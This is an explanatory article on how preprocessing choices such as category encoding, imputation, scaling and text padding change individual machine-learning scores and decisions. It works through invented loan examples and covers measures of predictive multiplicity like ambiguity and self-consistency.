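# How preprocessing choices change individual machine-learning outputs, and what reduces the effect

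## How a person's record becomes a score, and where choices enter

In machine learning, preprocessing covers all the steps that turn data from its rawest available form into the input of a learning algorithm. Lenders, employers and hospitals hold records made of words, dates, codes and blanks, while many learning algorithms accept only a table of numbers with no gaps. Developers can often defend more than one method of converting these records, and deciding which to use is a preprocessing choice. Two developers who choose differently can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give the same person different scores or decisions.

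The pipeline is the whole sequence from raw record through preprocessing and model to the threshold that turns a score into a decision. The individual output is the score or decision that one case receives at the end. In *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, a review for people who build prediction models in applied fields, Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) write the finished prediction model as a chain of functions. If f₁ fills in missing values, f₂ takes logarithms and f₃ is a fitted decision tree, then the prediction for a record x is f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). In this view, preprocessing is part of the prediction model, so a lender who changes f₁ has a different model even if the tree stays the same.

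### One loan application

Dana, an invented loan applicant, has a record with the job category "driver", an empty income field, and a note she typed: "Hours vary, not behind on any bills." The lender trains a model to predict default, using past borrowers' records and whether each of them repaid.

The job category needs encoding, which means representing it as numbers. Suppose the form offers four jobs: clerk, driver, nurse and welder. One-hot encoding gives each job its own column, so Dana has a 1 under "driver" and a 0 under the other three. Label encoding assigns each job a whole number, often in alphabetical order, so if clerk is 0, driver is 1. Target encoding replaces the job with the default rate of past borrowers who held it. All three are ordinary practice, and *The AI Data Scientist* (2025), which describes a team of AI agents that analyze data, lists them as options for its preprocessing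 agent.

The developer fills Dana's empty income field with an estimated value, a step called imputation. Suppose five past borrowers earned 20, 24, 26, 30 and 100 thousand a year. Their mean is 40 and their median is 26, and a developer could defend using either. Sauer and colleagues also mention drawing a value at random from those observed, and they point out that the order of the steps is a choice too. If the developer takes logarithms first and then fills the gap with the mean, Dana's value is equivalent to about 33. She could therefore enter the model as earning 40, 33 or 26 thousand, depending only on the developer's choices.

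Scaling puts columns on comparable ranges. Min-max scaling sets the lowest income to 0 and the highest to 1, so here one high earner pushes the other four borrowers into the bottom eighth of the range. Standard scaling subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while robust scaling uses the median and the spread of the middle half of the values instead. The choice matters for algorithms that compare distances between people or penalise large coefficients, but it matters little for a decision tree. A tree cuts one column at a time and can put the same people on each side of a cut under all three methods.

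Dana's note needs featurisation, which means turning text into numerical input. The developer could count words, or use a language model to convert the note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Another option is serialisation, which means writing the entire record out as text and having a language model produce the score from it. Ignoring the note is defensible too. Even word counting involves a further choice, since many routines first delete very common words, and standard lists of such words include "not". Deleting them from Dana's note leaves "hours", "vary", "behind" and "bills".

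Next, the developer fits the model, using an algorithm to search for the parameters that best predict repayment among past borrowers. The developer picks the algorithm, its settings and often a random seed. Finally, the lender applies a threshold, such as refusing anyone whose predicted chance of default is 10% or more. If one pipeline gives Dana 9.6% and another gives her 10.3%, she gets the loan under the first but not the second. A shift of the same size would not change the decision for an applicant at 2%.

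With three options each for encoding, filling in missing values, scaling and handling the note, there are already 81 possible pipelines before anyone chooses an algorithm. Often nobody compares them. Sauer and colleagues observe that no complete list of preprocessing options exists, because many have no formal default and are spread across different software packages. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) examined two automated tools, AutoGluon and H2O, which impute, encode and normalise data internally. Systems of this type usually return a single best model, so a lender who relies on one may never learn that other preprocessing choices were possible.

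### Relabelling a record and changing what it contains

Suppose the lender reorders the job list so that "driver" has the code 3 instead of 1. No information is lost, because anyone with the key can recover the job. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026), a study of data for detecting intrusions into farm networks, describes common encodings as bijections, which are one-to-one relabellings that a user can undo.

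The order of the codes can still change the output. A linear model with one coefficient for the job code has to place drivers between clerks and nurses if their code lies between those two. A decision tree is less constrained, and *Provenance, Not Behaviour* treats trees as unaffected by relabelling, which is true only if the tree can split as often as it needs. Separating drivers from everyone else takes two splits when the codes are in alphabetical order, but only one when "driver" is last. A tree with a strict depth limit may therefore separate drivers under the second order but not the first.

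Other choices discard information. The developer may merge rare jobs into "other", ignore the notes, or delete the records of all past borrowers whose income is blank. If people with irregular hours leave that field empty more often, deleting those records gives the model fewer people like Dana to learn from. *The potential and perils of preprocessing* (2013), a paper on the statistical theory of preprocessing, states that preprocessing decisions "constrain all later analyses and are typically irreversible".

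Some preprocessing choices add information to a person's record. Target encoding adds information from other people's repayment histories to Dana's row, and an embedding adds associations from the language model's training text. Imputation can both add and remove information. Filling in the median adds a guess about Dana's income and erases the fact that she left the field blank, unless the developer adds a column that marks the gap. Without that column, her income entry is identical to that of a driver who reported 26 thousand.

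Evidence about borrowers can guide some of these choices but not others. The reasons people leave the income field blank could favour one way of filling it. But no fact about borrowers makes alphabetical order the right order for jobs, although one order may suit a particular algorithm better.

### Training time and use time

Some preprocessing steps use quantities that the developer estimates from the training data, such as a mean income or the default rate of drivers. Others, such as taking a logarithm or adding two columns, use only the record itself. Sauer and colleagues distinguish the two because estimated quantities have to be kept with the model. When Dana applies, the lender should fill her blank with the mean of the past borrowers in the training data, not a new mean from this week's applicants. Scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls and recommended practices*, part of the manual for a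 widely used Python library, gives the same rule that any transformation used in training must also apply to later data, including data in production. This can be difficult because, as Sauer and colleagues note, studies presenting new prediction models frequently fail to report their preprocessing, so later users have to guess at it.

Estimated quantities can also make a model's test results misleading. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) recommends keeping all learned preprocessing inside the training portion of the data, and warns particularly about target encoding. If only a few past borrowers were welders and one of them is in the test set, that person's own repayment can affect the number that replaces "welder". The model then looks more accurate than it is, which undermines a claim that two pipelines are equally accurate.

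Some preprocessing steps apply only during training. A developer may duplicate defaulters' records so that the training data contains enough of them, but has no reason to duplicate Dana's record when scoring her. The developer can also delete past borrowers' incomplete records, but Dana is waiting for an answer, so if her record is incomplete, the lender must fill the gap, use a model that accepts missing values, or refer her to a person. Other choices arise only when the model is in use. If next month's form adds "courier", a job absent from the training data, someone has to decide what number will represent it.

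A preprocessing choice can therefore affect an applicant in two ways. It can change the numbers in the applicant's own row, as when Dana's income becomes 26 instead of 40. It can also change the training table, which changes the fitted model that scores everybody. An applicant with no missing fields may get a different decision because of how the developer filled in other people's missing incomes.

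### Why overall accuracy does not reveal the change

Developers usually compare pipelines by accuracy, the share of cases a pipeline gets right. Accuracy is typically the main or only criterion for choosing a model, according to *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022), a paper on the legal and ethical side of equally accurate models.

Suppose a lender tests pipelines A and B on n people whose outcomes are known. Let b be the number of people only A classifies correctly and c the number only B classifies correctly. The two accuracies differ by (b − c)/n. If the decision is yes or no, the share of people who get different decisions from the two pipelines is (b + c)/n. If b and c are both 50 in a test of 1,000 people, the accuracies are identical, but 100 people get a different decision depending on which pipeline the lender uses.

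*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two models, one 90% accurate and the other 91%. They differ on at least 1% of cases, when the second model corrects some of the first one's mistakes and makes no new ones, and on at most 19%, when their mistakes do not overlap. The 19% is the sum of the two error rates, and *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that this sum is an upper bound in general. That paper also notes that two imperfect models can agree on every case, including their mistakes. Accuracy thus limits how much two pipelines can disagree, but does not determine how much they disagree within that limit.

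The direction of a change also matters to the person being scored. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023), which studies updates to models already in use, uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A lender who switches to a more accurate model may still produce many negative flips, as long as the corrections outnumber them. Two models may also agree on the decision while giving quite different probabilities, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out. Accuracy does not measure this difference, which can cost the borrower money if the lender uses the score to set the interest rate.

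### The Rashomon set and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew about the problem of many equally good models long before anyone applied it to loan decisions. Breiman (2001), in the essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named it the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In his simplest example, an analyst looks for the best five predictors out of 30. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman was concerned that each of these gives a different explanation of which variables are important, and he did not discuss the effect on individual cases. He also observed that a slight change in the data, or in how the analyst builds the model, can cause a jump from one good model to another. Preprocessing choices are changes of this kind.

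The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. It contains all models in a class whose error is within a stated margin of the best one:

R(ε) = { h in H : error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε }

Here H is the class of models under consideration, h₀ is the best of them (or a stand-in for it), and ε is the margin. Woźnica and colleagues credit the idea to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who studied how much a variable's importance varies across such a set in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). The analyst has to choose ε, and increasing it can add models to the set but never remove them.

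In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) gave the name predictive multiplicity to the situation where similarly accurate models for one task make different predictions for the same case, and they proposed formal measures of its severity. Their toy example has 100 people and two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination of answers. The outcome is positive for people with exactly one "yes". A linear classifier, which separates the classes with one straight line, can classify at most three of the four groups correctly. Four classifiers tie at 75% accuracy, each wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and for each of the 100 people, one classifier's prediction differs from that of the other three.

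The example keeps the preprocessing fixed, but the tie depends on it. With a third column that marks whether the two answers differ, a linear classifier gets all 100 people right and the conflict disappears. The choice of columns, made before any fitting, therefore determined how many equally good models there were.

Research on multiplicity left preprocessing aside for years. Before counting competing models, Marx and colleagues converted the features in their criminal reoffending datasets to yes-or-no form and dropped examples with missing entries. This simplification was reasonable because holding the table and the model class fixed let them compute their measures exactly. It also became the usual practice. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 80 papers and found that much of the work that formalises the problem considers only one class of models, a "fixed,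 pre-processed dataset", or both.

Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025), in *Data as a Lever*, suggest two reasons why researchers have studied data processing less than modelling. It is hard to foresee how a data-processing decision will affect a model without training it, and researchers customarily work with datasets that someone else has already cleaned. In the neighbouring field of algorithmic fairness, *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that most research effort went into the modelling stage. Researchers can also produce competing models with almost no effort by rerunning the training with a new random seed instead of varying the data processing, but *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) argues that this common practice underestimates the problem.

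Research has since begun to cover data and preprocessing, but unevenly. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) attributed conflicting predictions to unreliable data, and *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity* (2024) varied two preprocessing steps. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the Rashomon set across several model classes and their settings, but for a single given dataset. Much of the available evidence on conflicting predictions therefore comes from changing the seed, settings or training sample, and applies to Dana's blank income field only by analogy.

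There are three main questions about a preprocessing choice: how it changes one person's output, how large the effect is when researchers measure it, and what reduces the effect. Whether a refusal that depends on such a choice should be called arbitrary is a further question, to be considered after these or alongside them.

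## Measuring how far one person's result depends on the choice

Four quantities, all simple enough to compute by hand, describe how far people's results depend on a preprocessing choice. The disagreement rate compares two pipelines, ambiguity covers a whole set of pipelines, and self-consistency and the score range each describe one person's results. Ganesh and colleagues list 24 measures of multiplicity in their review, but some of these concern explanations, recommendation lists or group fairness.

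### Four measures on one small table

Suppose a lender tests three pipelines on five past borrowers. Pipeline A fills blank incomes with the mean, B with the mean of the logarithms, and C with the median. Everything else is the same, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is 10% or more. The choice of fill value can change the predictions even for borrowers who stated their income.

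| Borrower | Outcome | Pipeline A | Pipeline B | Pipeline C | Self-consistency | Score range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Femi | repaid | 10.4%, refuse | 9.1%, lend | 8.8%, lend | 1/3 | 8.8–10.4% |
| Grace | defaulted | 11.2%, refuse | 9.7%, lend | 10.9%, refuse | 1/3 | 9.7–11.2% |
| Hugo | repaid | 9.5%, lend | 9.8%, lend | 10.3%, refuse | 1/3 | 9.5–10.3% |
| Ines | repaid | 2.1%, lend | 2.0%, lend | 2.3%, lend | 1 | 2.0–2.3% |
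| Jack | defaulted | 24%, refuse | 31%, refuse | 18%, refuse | 1 | 18–31% |

Each pipeline makes one mistake. A refuses Femi, B lends to Grace, and C refuses Hugo, so all three are 80% accurate.

The disagreement rate is the share of the n people on whom two pipelines decide differently:

D(A, B) = (number of people with A(x) ≠ B(x)) / n

A and B differ on Femi and Grace, which gives 2/5, or 40%. The other two pairs of pipelines also come to 40%.

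Ambiguity is the share of people on whom at least two pipelines in the set decide differently. Marx and colleagues define it relative to a baseline model h₀, the one the lender would normally use:

ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

S is the set of competing models, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. When decisions are yes-or-no, ambiguity is the same whichever model in the set is the baseline, because if two models conflict, one of them must also conflict with the baseline. Femi, Grace and Hugo each get conflicting decisions, so the ambiguity is 3/5, meaning that the choice of pipeline matters to 60% of these borrowers. Marx and colleagues also define discrepancy, the largest share of decisions that would change if a single competitor replaced the baseline, which is 40% here.

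Self-consistency is the probability that two models drawn from the same procedure agree on a given case. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, introduced it for models that differ in their random sample of training data. If B₀ models would lend to a person and B₁ would refuse, and B is their total, the estimate is

SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The subtracted fraction is the share of model pairs that disagree about this person. For Femi it is 2 × 2 × 1 / (3 × 2) = 2/3, so Femi's self-consistency (SC) is 1/3. The procedure in this example is to pick one of the three pipelines at random. The five borrowers have an average self-consistency of 0.6 and an average disagreement rate of 0.4. These averages always add up to 1 because both count the same pairs.

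A value of 1/3 is possible partly because there are only three models. With many models the minimum is about 0.5, which occurs when they split evenly, so an estimate from a handful of models is unreliable. Cooper and colleagues typically trained 101 models. With random forests on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least about 18% of the forests gave the minority prediction for each of them. Nearly a quarter of the people were close to 0.5, where picking one forest is like tossing a coin. A decision with high self-consistency can still be wrong, because the models can all make the same mistake.

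The score range runs from the lowest to the highest score that any pipeline g in the set gives a person:

V(x) = [min g(x), max g(x)]

Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, call this the viable prediction range and point out that some values inside it may be unattainable by any competing model. Jack's range is 13 points wide, yet every pipeline refuses him, while Hugo's is only 0.8 points wide but includes the threshold. In a simulated example by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, two models of almost equal quality made identical yes-or-no predictions for all 400 cases, but one estimated a particular case's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) sorts measures into score-based and decision-based ones.

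### The limit that accuracy sets

The upper limit on disagreement mentioned earlier, the sum of two error rates, has a short derivation. If two classifiers give a person different yes-or-no decisions, one must be right and the other wrong. They therefore disagree on exactly those people whom one of them misclassifies and the other does not. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates and w the share of people whom both misclassify. Then

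D = e₁ + e₂ − 2w

Since w cannot be negative, D is at most e₁ + e₂. Two models that are each 80% accurate can therefore differ on up to 40% of people. Any two pipelines in the table reach this limit because they share no mistakes. If their mistakes were statistically independent, w would be 4% and they would differ on 32% of people. With more than two classes, two models can both be wrong about the same person and still disagree, so the equation no longer holds, but D is still at most e₁ + e₂.

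Marx and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a baseline with error rate e₀ and competitors within a margin ε of it, which limits the share of people on whom a competitor and the baseline can differ to 2e₀ + ε. In their version of the COMPAS data, the best linear classifier had an error rate of 32.7%, so a competitor within one percentage point could in principle differ from it on 66.4% of people. The largest disagreement they found was 17%. The limit is of little help for a model that makes many errors but is informative for an accurate one, since two models that are each 99% accurate differ on at most 2% of people.

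Ambiguity has a looser limit, the sum of all the pipelines' error rates, because a person can get conflicting decisions only if at least one pipeline is wrong about them. For three pipelines that are each 80% accurate, the limit is 60%, the value in the table. For five, it is 100%, so everyone could get conflicting decisions.

### Why ambiguity depends on how many models there are

Adding a pipeline to a set can create a conflict about a person, but it cannot remove one that already exists. Ambiguity can therefore only stay the same or grow. Suppose a share c of all the pipelines a developer might build would refuse a certain applicant, and the developer draws k of them independently. The probability that the k pipelines include both decisions is

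1 − (1 − c)ᵏ − cᵏ

If c is 1%, the applicant's chance of being counted as ambiguous is about 3% in a study of three pipelines, 63% in a study of 100, and over 99% in a study of 500, even though the applicant's situation is the same in each case.

The variety of the models matters as well as their number. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 44% when they searched all linear classifiers within one percentage point of the best, but 10% when they used a pool of 1,100 logistic regressions that differed only in the strength of two penalties on the coefficients. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) trained decision trees on another version of the COMPAS data, varying both the training sample and the settings. With 500 trees the ambiguity was 48%, close to the 52% for the complete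 set of more than two million good trees.

Ambiguity figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same number of models, generated them in the same way and applied the same margin of accuracy. Otherwise, an ambiguity of 10% in one study and 44% in another does not show that the second problem is four times as severe. The same caution applies to the score range, which can widen but not narrow as models are added.

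Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest a measure that gives less weight to rare disagreement between models. A person's conflict ratio is the share of models that give them the less common prediction, from 0 to 0.5, and δ-ambiguity is the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level δ. When δ is 0, this is the same as ordinary ambiguity. When δ is higher, δ-ambiguity can rise or fall as models are added, because new models can raise or lower a person's conflict ratio. Self-consistency can also rise or fall as models are added.

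### Changes that happen when nobody alters a choice

Many training methods use random numbers, for example to set a neural network's starting weights or to pick the records for each tree in a random forest, so retraining the same pipeline with a new random seed can change a person's score. If a developer switches from mean to median imputation, retrains, and finds that 6% of decisions have changed, the imputation may not be the cause, because a new seed alone might have changed 5%.

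Repeated runs can separate the two effects. Suppose a share p of the runs with mean imputation and a share q of the runs with median imputation refuse Dana. Two independent runs, one of each kind, disagree about her with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same kind disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for mean imputation or 2q(1 − q) for median. Subtracting the average of these same-kind probabilities from the first probability leaves (p − q)². If p is 30% and q is 70%, runs with different imputation disagree 58% of the time and runs with the same imputation 42% of the time. The 16-point excess is the square of the 40-point difference between p and q (0.4² = 0.16). If p and q are both 50%, runs disagree 50% of the time whether their imputation is the same or different, and the choice of imputation has no effect on her chance of refusal.

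Results from a single run can be misleading. *Replication Failure and Trivial Baselines in Road-Level Crash Prediction* (2026) measured how a model's overall performance, rather than its output for individual cases, changed when it had nine years of London crash history instead of five. With one seed, performance fell by 0.72 points in one borough and rose by 2.98 in another. Over five seeds, the effect in Lambeth, one of the two boroughs, ranged from −1.79 to +1.53, and the pooled estimate for both was −0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

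In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) measured how much individual scores vary between reruns. They trained each model 100 times and scored the same 10,000 test cases after every run. In one condition, they drew a new training sample each time. In the other, they kept the training data fixed and changed only the seed, which controls the starting weights and the order in which the network processes the data. For each person, they recorded the width of the range containing the middle 95% of scores and the share of pairs of runs that led to different treatment decisions, which equals 1 minus self-consistency.

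Part of the work used simulated patients, whose true risk Miller and Blume knew. For those with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the average width of the score range, in percentage points, was:

| Model | 500 training cases, new sample | 500 cases, new seed only | 5,000 cases, new sample | 5,000 cases, new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic fitting | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
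| Logistic regression, stochastic fitting | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

The average accuracy of these models was almost the same in every condition, between 73% and 74.1%. In neural networks, the variation from the seed was 60% as wide as the variation from new training data with the larger training set, but only 28% as wide with 500 cases. Miller and Blume describe the two as comparable, which is fair only for the larger set. The two rows for logistic regression also show that how a developer fits a model can matter as much as the type of model, since deterministic fitting removes the seed's effect entirely.

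Training on more data did not reliably reduce how often the seed changed a decision. For the neural network, pairs of runs disagreed 6.2% of the time in this risk group when trained on 500 cases and 6.9% when trained on 5,000. In the next group up, with a true risk of 50% to 60%, disagreement rose from 8.3% to 11.1%. Patients far from the decision threshold of about 53% almost always got the same decision.

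Miller and Blume repeated the experiment with real data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The risks predicted for the same patient again varied more with neural networks than with logistic regression. Much of this variation was among patients whose risk was well above the treatment threshold of about 7%, so it often didn't change the recommendation. Neither experiment varied preprocessing, but they show that if a developer trains such a network once with each of two imputation methods and a patient's risk changes by ten points, the seed alone could explain the change.

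### Changes without any retraining

A fitted model can also give different outputs for the same text under different computing conditions. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and kept the 158 that clearly beat random guessing. They changed one condition at a time while keeping the model's weights and the text fixed. Running a model twice under identical conditions gave exactly the same output, so they could attribute every change in output to the condition they had altered.

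The largest effect came from padding, the filler that software adds so that all texts in a batch have equal length. Changing the padded length altered about 10% of the predicted labels. All of these changes were in classifiers based on GPT-2, where about one comparison in five gave a different label. Classifiers based on BERT had no changes. The GPT-2 classifiers had the filler on the left and numbered each word by its place in the padded text, so adding filler changed every real word's position number and therefore the model's input. Padding is thus a preprocessing choice, although developers may regard it as a technical detail.

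Other conditions affected only the arithmetic. A computer rounds numbers as it adds them, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. At full precision, changing the number of texts in a batch changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons. In a format that stores fewer digits, the same change moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points. Moving a model from full precision on a graphics processor to 8-bit numbers on an ordinary processor changed about 0.3% of labels for the BERT classifiers. For the most affected type of GPT-2 classifier, it changed 5.6% of labels on average and 39% in the worst case.

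Kasa and colleagues also prove that a label stays the same whenever the most probable class's lead over the next one is greater than the sum of the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. With two classes at 60% and 40%, for instance, the lead is 20 points, so each probability has to shift by at least 10 points to change the label. This is why small rounding differences changed labels only when the leading classes were nearly tied. A developer comparing two ways of preparing text should therefore keep the computing conditions fixed, or rounding may account for some of the difference.

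### Changes from outcomes that could have been different

For a borrower with a 10% chance of default, the training data record only whether the borrower defaulted. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) studies how much a person's score depends on chance in these past outcomes. It defines a person's regret as the variance of that person's score when every outcome in the training data is redrawn from its true probability.

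Each loan is repaid or defaulted on only once, so George and colleagues estimate regret by simulation. They fit a model, then many times over draw new outcomes from its predicted probabilities and refit the model to them. They then compute the variance of each person's scores. The estimate depends on the first model being reasonable. If that model gives only probabilities of 0 and 1, the simulated outcomes never change and the estimated regret is zero for everyone.

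For logistic regression, the regret can be approximated by a formula. When a group of n people has one column to itself and shares no other features with anyone, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/n, where p is the group's probability of the outcome. If p is 10%, a job held by 20 past borrowers has a regret of 0.0045, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. With 2,000 past borrowers, the standard deviation is 0.67 points. People in rare categories can therefore get much less stable scores. In a bank marketing dataset of about 41,000 people with one-hot encoded categories, the approximation failed for three groups of 14, 16 and 80 people who each shared a rare category.

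George and colleagues also estimated regret for 13 million American home loans, using data from the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Regret was below 0.0001 for 98% of the loans, which means a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The highest value was 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points. Loans with a recorded late payment were more likely to have high regret.

This variation does not distort a comparison of two preprocessing choices the way a new seed does, because both versions learn from the same recorded outcomes. It is still useful for judging how large the effect of a choice is. If switching between two encodings moves a welder's score by two points, but different luck among past welders would typically have moved it by seven, the encoding is a minor part of the uncertainty about that score.

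### Testing one preprocessing choice

A sound test changes one choice and compares the result with the variation that would have occurred anyway:

1. Score the same people with both versions. If one version drops incomplete records from the test data, the two disagreement rates describe different groups.
2. Divide the data into training and test parts once, before any preprocessing, and use that split for both versions. The whole comparison can then be repeated on other splits, as Cooper and colleagues did with ten, in case the first was unusual.
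3. Keep every other step, setting and computing condition fixed, including the decision threshold. A new threshold changes decisions by itself, so its effect needs a separate test.
4. Train each version many times with different seeds. Using the same seed for both is no substitute, because an extra column can change how the training uses its random numbers. With 100 runs, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, but with five runs it is 22.
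5. Report the change in each person's average score next to the spread of their scores across reruns. For decisions, report how often runs of different versions disagree next to how often runs of the same version do.

The rerun figures should be separate for each version, because preprocessing can affect the amount of disagreement between reruns as well as the scores. In an income-prediction dataset with missing values, Ganesh and colleagues found that the choice of imputation method could shift the measured multiplicity from 14% to 24%.

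## Encoding categories as numbers

The effect of encoding on a person's score depends largely on how the learning algorithm uses the numbers. Two encodings that give identical predictions in a plain linear model can give different predictions when the model has a penalty on its coefficients.

### Four encodings of one variable

Suppose the lender has 800 past borrowers in four jobs, and 40 of them defaulted.

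| Job | Borrowers | Defaults | One-hot | Reference | Integer | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 500 | 25 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Driver | 100 | 10 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Nurse | 198 | 4 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 2 | 2% |
| Welder | 2 | 1 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 3 | 50% |

Reference coding, or dummy coding, is one-hot encoding with one column dropped. Here the developer dropped the column for clerks, so a clerk has zeros in all the remaining columns and "clerk" is the reference category. Developers drop a column because the one-hot columns always add up to 1, so many different sets of coefficients give a linear model the same predictions. Wright and König (2019), in *Splitting on categorical predictors in random forests*, use "dummy coding" for the version with a dropped column, while *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) uses "dummy encoding" as another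 name for one-hot. A description that mentions only dummy variables may therefore leave unclear whether the developer dropped a column, or which one.

Target encoding, unlike integer encoding, puts the jobs in a meaningful order, but the 50% for welders comes from only two people. Developers therefore usually pull each rate towards the overall rate. *When is simple target encoding optimal* (2026) gives the usual formula:

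r = (k + mμ) / (n + m)

Here k is the number of defaults among the n borrowers with that job, μ is the overall default rate (5% in the example), and m sets the strength of the smoothing. With m = 10, welders get 12.5% and drivers 9.5%. With m = 100, welders get 5.9% and drivers 7.5%. Welders therefore appear riskier than drivers in the model's input when m = 10, but safer when m = 100. A job with no past borrowers gets 5% in both cases. Rare categories can account for many predictions. *When is simple target encoding optimal* examined advertising click logs and book data in which between 17% and 42% of test predictions were for categories with at most one training record.

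*Which Leakage Types Matter* (2026) found that calculating target encoding from all the data, including the test cases, inflated the AUC by 0.021 across 1,208 datasets. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Integer encoding on all the data had almost no effect.

A similar problem can arise inside a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the records. Developers often test each tree on the records outside its sample. Smith, Biggs and colleagues (2024), in *Out of (the) bag*, tested this method on random data with three classes, where the expected error rate is 67%. Integer codes gave that rate, but target encoding calculated before the sampling gave a lower one, and the gap grew with more categories and fewer records. The advantage disappeared on a separate test set, except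 in the smallest samples.

### The reference category, with and without a penalty

Suppose a lender predicts how many late payments an applicant will make in a year, using only the district where the applicant lives. The data contain 10 past borrowers from each of districts A, B and C, with averages of 2, 5 and 8 late payments. The lender refuses anyone whose prediction is above 5.

Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. With A as the reference category, the intercept is 2, living in B adds 3, and living in C adds 6. With C as the reference, the intercept is 8, living in A subtracts 6, and living in B subtracts 3. The predictions are 2, 5 and 8 either way. The model has three free numbers for three districts, so it can match all three averages whichever district is the reference.

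Developers often add a penalty on large coefficients so that small samples do not produce extreme predictions. A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the squared coefficients to the loss, usually excluding the intercept. Each district's coefficient is its difference from the reference district, so the penalty pulls predictions for the other districts towards those for the reference district.

Let the penalty be 10, with A as the reference. Call the intercept a and the coefficients b and c. The model predicts a for district A, a + b for B and a + c for C. Leaving out the variation within districts, which no model of this kind can reduce, the developer minimises

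10(a − 2)² + 10(a + b − 5)² + 10(a + c − 8)² + 10(b² + c²)

Setting the derivatives for b and c to zero gives b = (5 − a)/2 and c = (8 − a)/2. The predictions for B and C are therefore halfway between their own averages and the prediction for A. Setting the derivative for a to zero makes the three errors add up to zero:

(a − 2) + (a − 5)/2 + (a − 8)/2 = 0

This gives a = 4.25, so the predictions are 4.25, 4.625 and 6.125. The same calculation with C as the reference gives 3.875, 5.375 and 5.75. The table compares these predictions with those from other codings of the same data.

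| Model | A | B | C | Squared error | Decision for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, any reference | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 | lend |
| Ridge, A as reference | 4.25 | 4.625 | 6.125 | 87.2 | lend |
| Ridge, C as reference | 3.875 | 5.375 | 5.75 | 87.2 | refuse |
| Ridge, B as reference | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 45.0 | lend |
| Ridge, no column dropped | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 45.0 | lend |
| Ridge, effect coding, A omitted | 2.75 | 5.375 | 6.875 | 19.7 | refuse |

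Using A or C as the reference gives the same total squared error, but everyone in B gets a loan with A and a refusal with C. A developer who compared the fit of all three would have a reason to prefer B, whose average is in the middle, but no reason to choose between A and C. The last row uses effect coding, which gives people in the omitted district −1 in every column, so coefficients measure distance from the average of the districts. If the developer omits A, people in B get a loan under reference coding but a refusal under effect coding.

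A reversal is easy in this example because B's average is exactly at the threshold. Switching the reference from A to C changes decisions in B only if the threshold is between 4.625 and 5.375. With a threshold of 5.5, the switch changes nobody's decision. More data shrinks the effect. With 1,000 borrowers per district and the same penalty, the two predictions for B are 4.97 and 5.03. The effect disappears without a penalty, and also under an extremely strong one, which pushes all three predictions to the overall average of 5.

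Gertheiss and Tutz explained the general problem in *Sparse Modeling of Categorial Explanatory Variables* (2010), using rents from 2,053 Munich households in 25 numbered districts. When coefficients are penalised, how much they shrink depends on the coding scheme and the reference category. The choice of reference is usually arbitrary for categories with no natural order, so renumbering the districts can change the fitted model. This follows from the form of the penalty, so no experiment is needed to show it.

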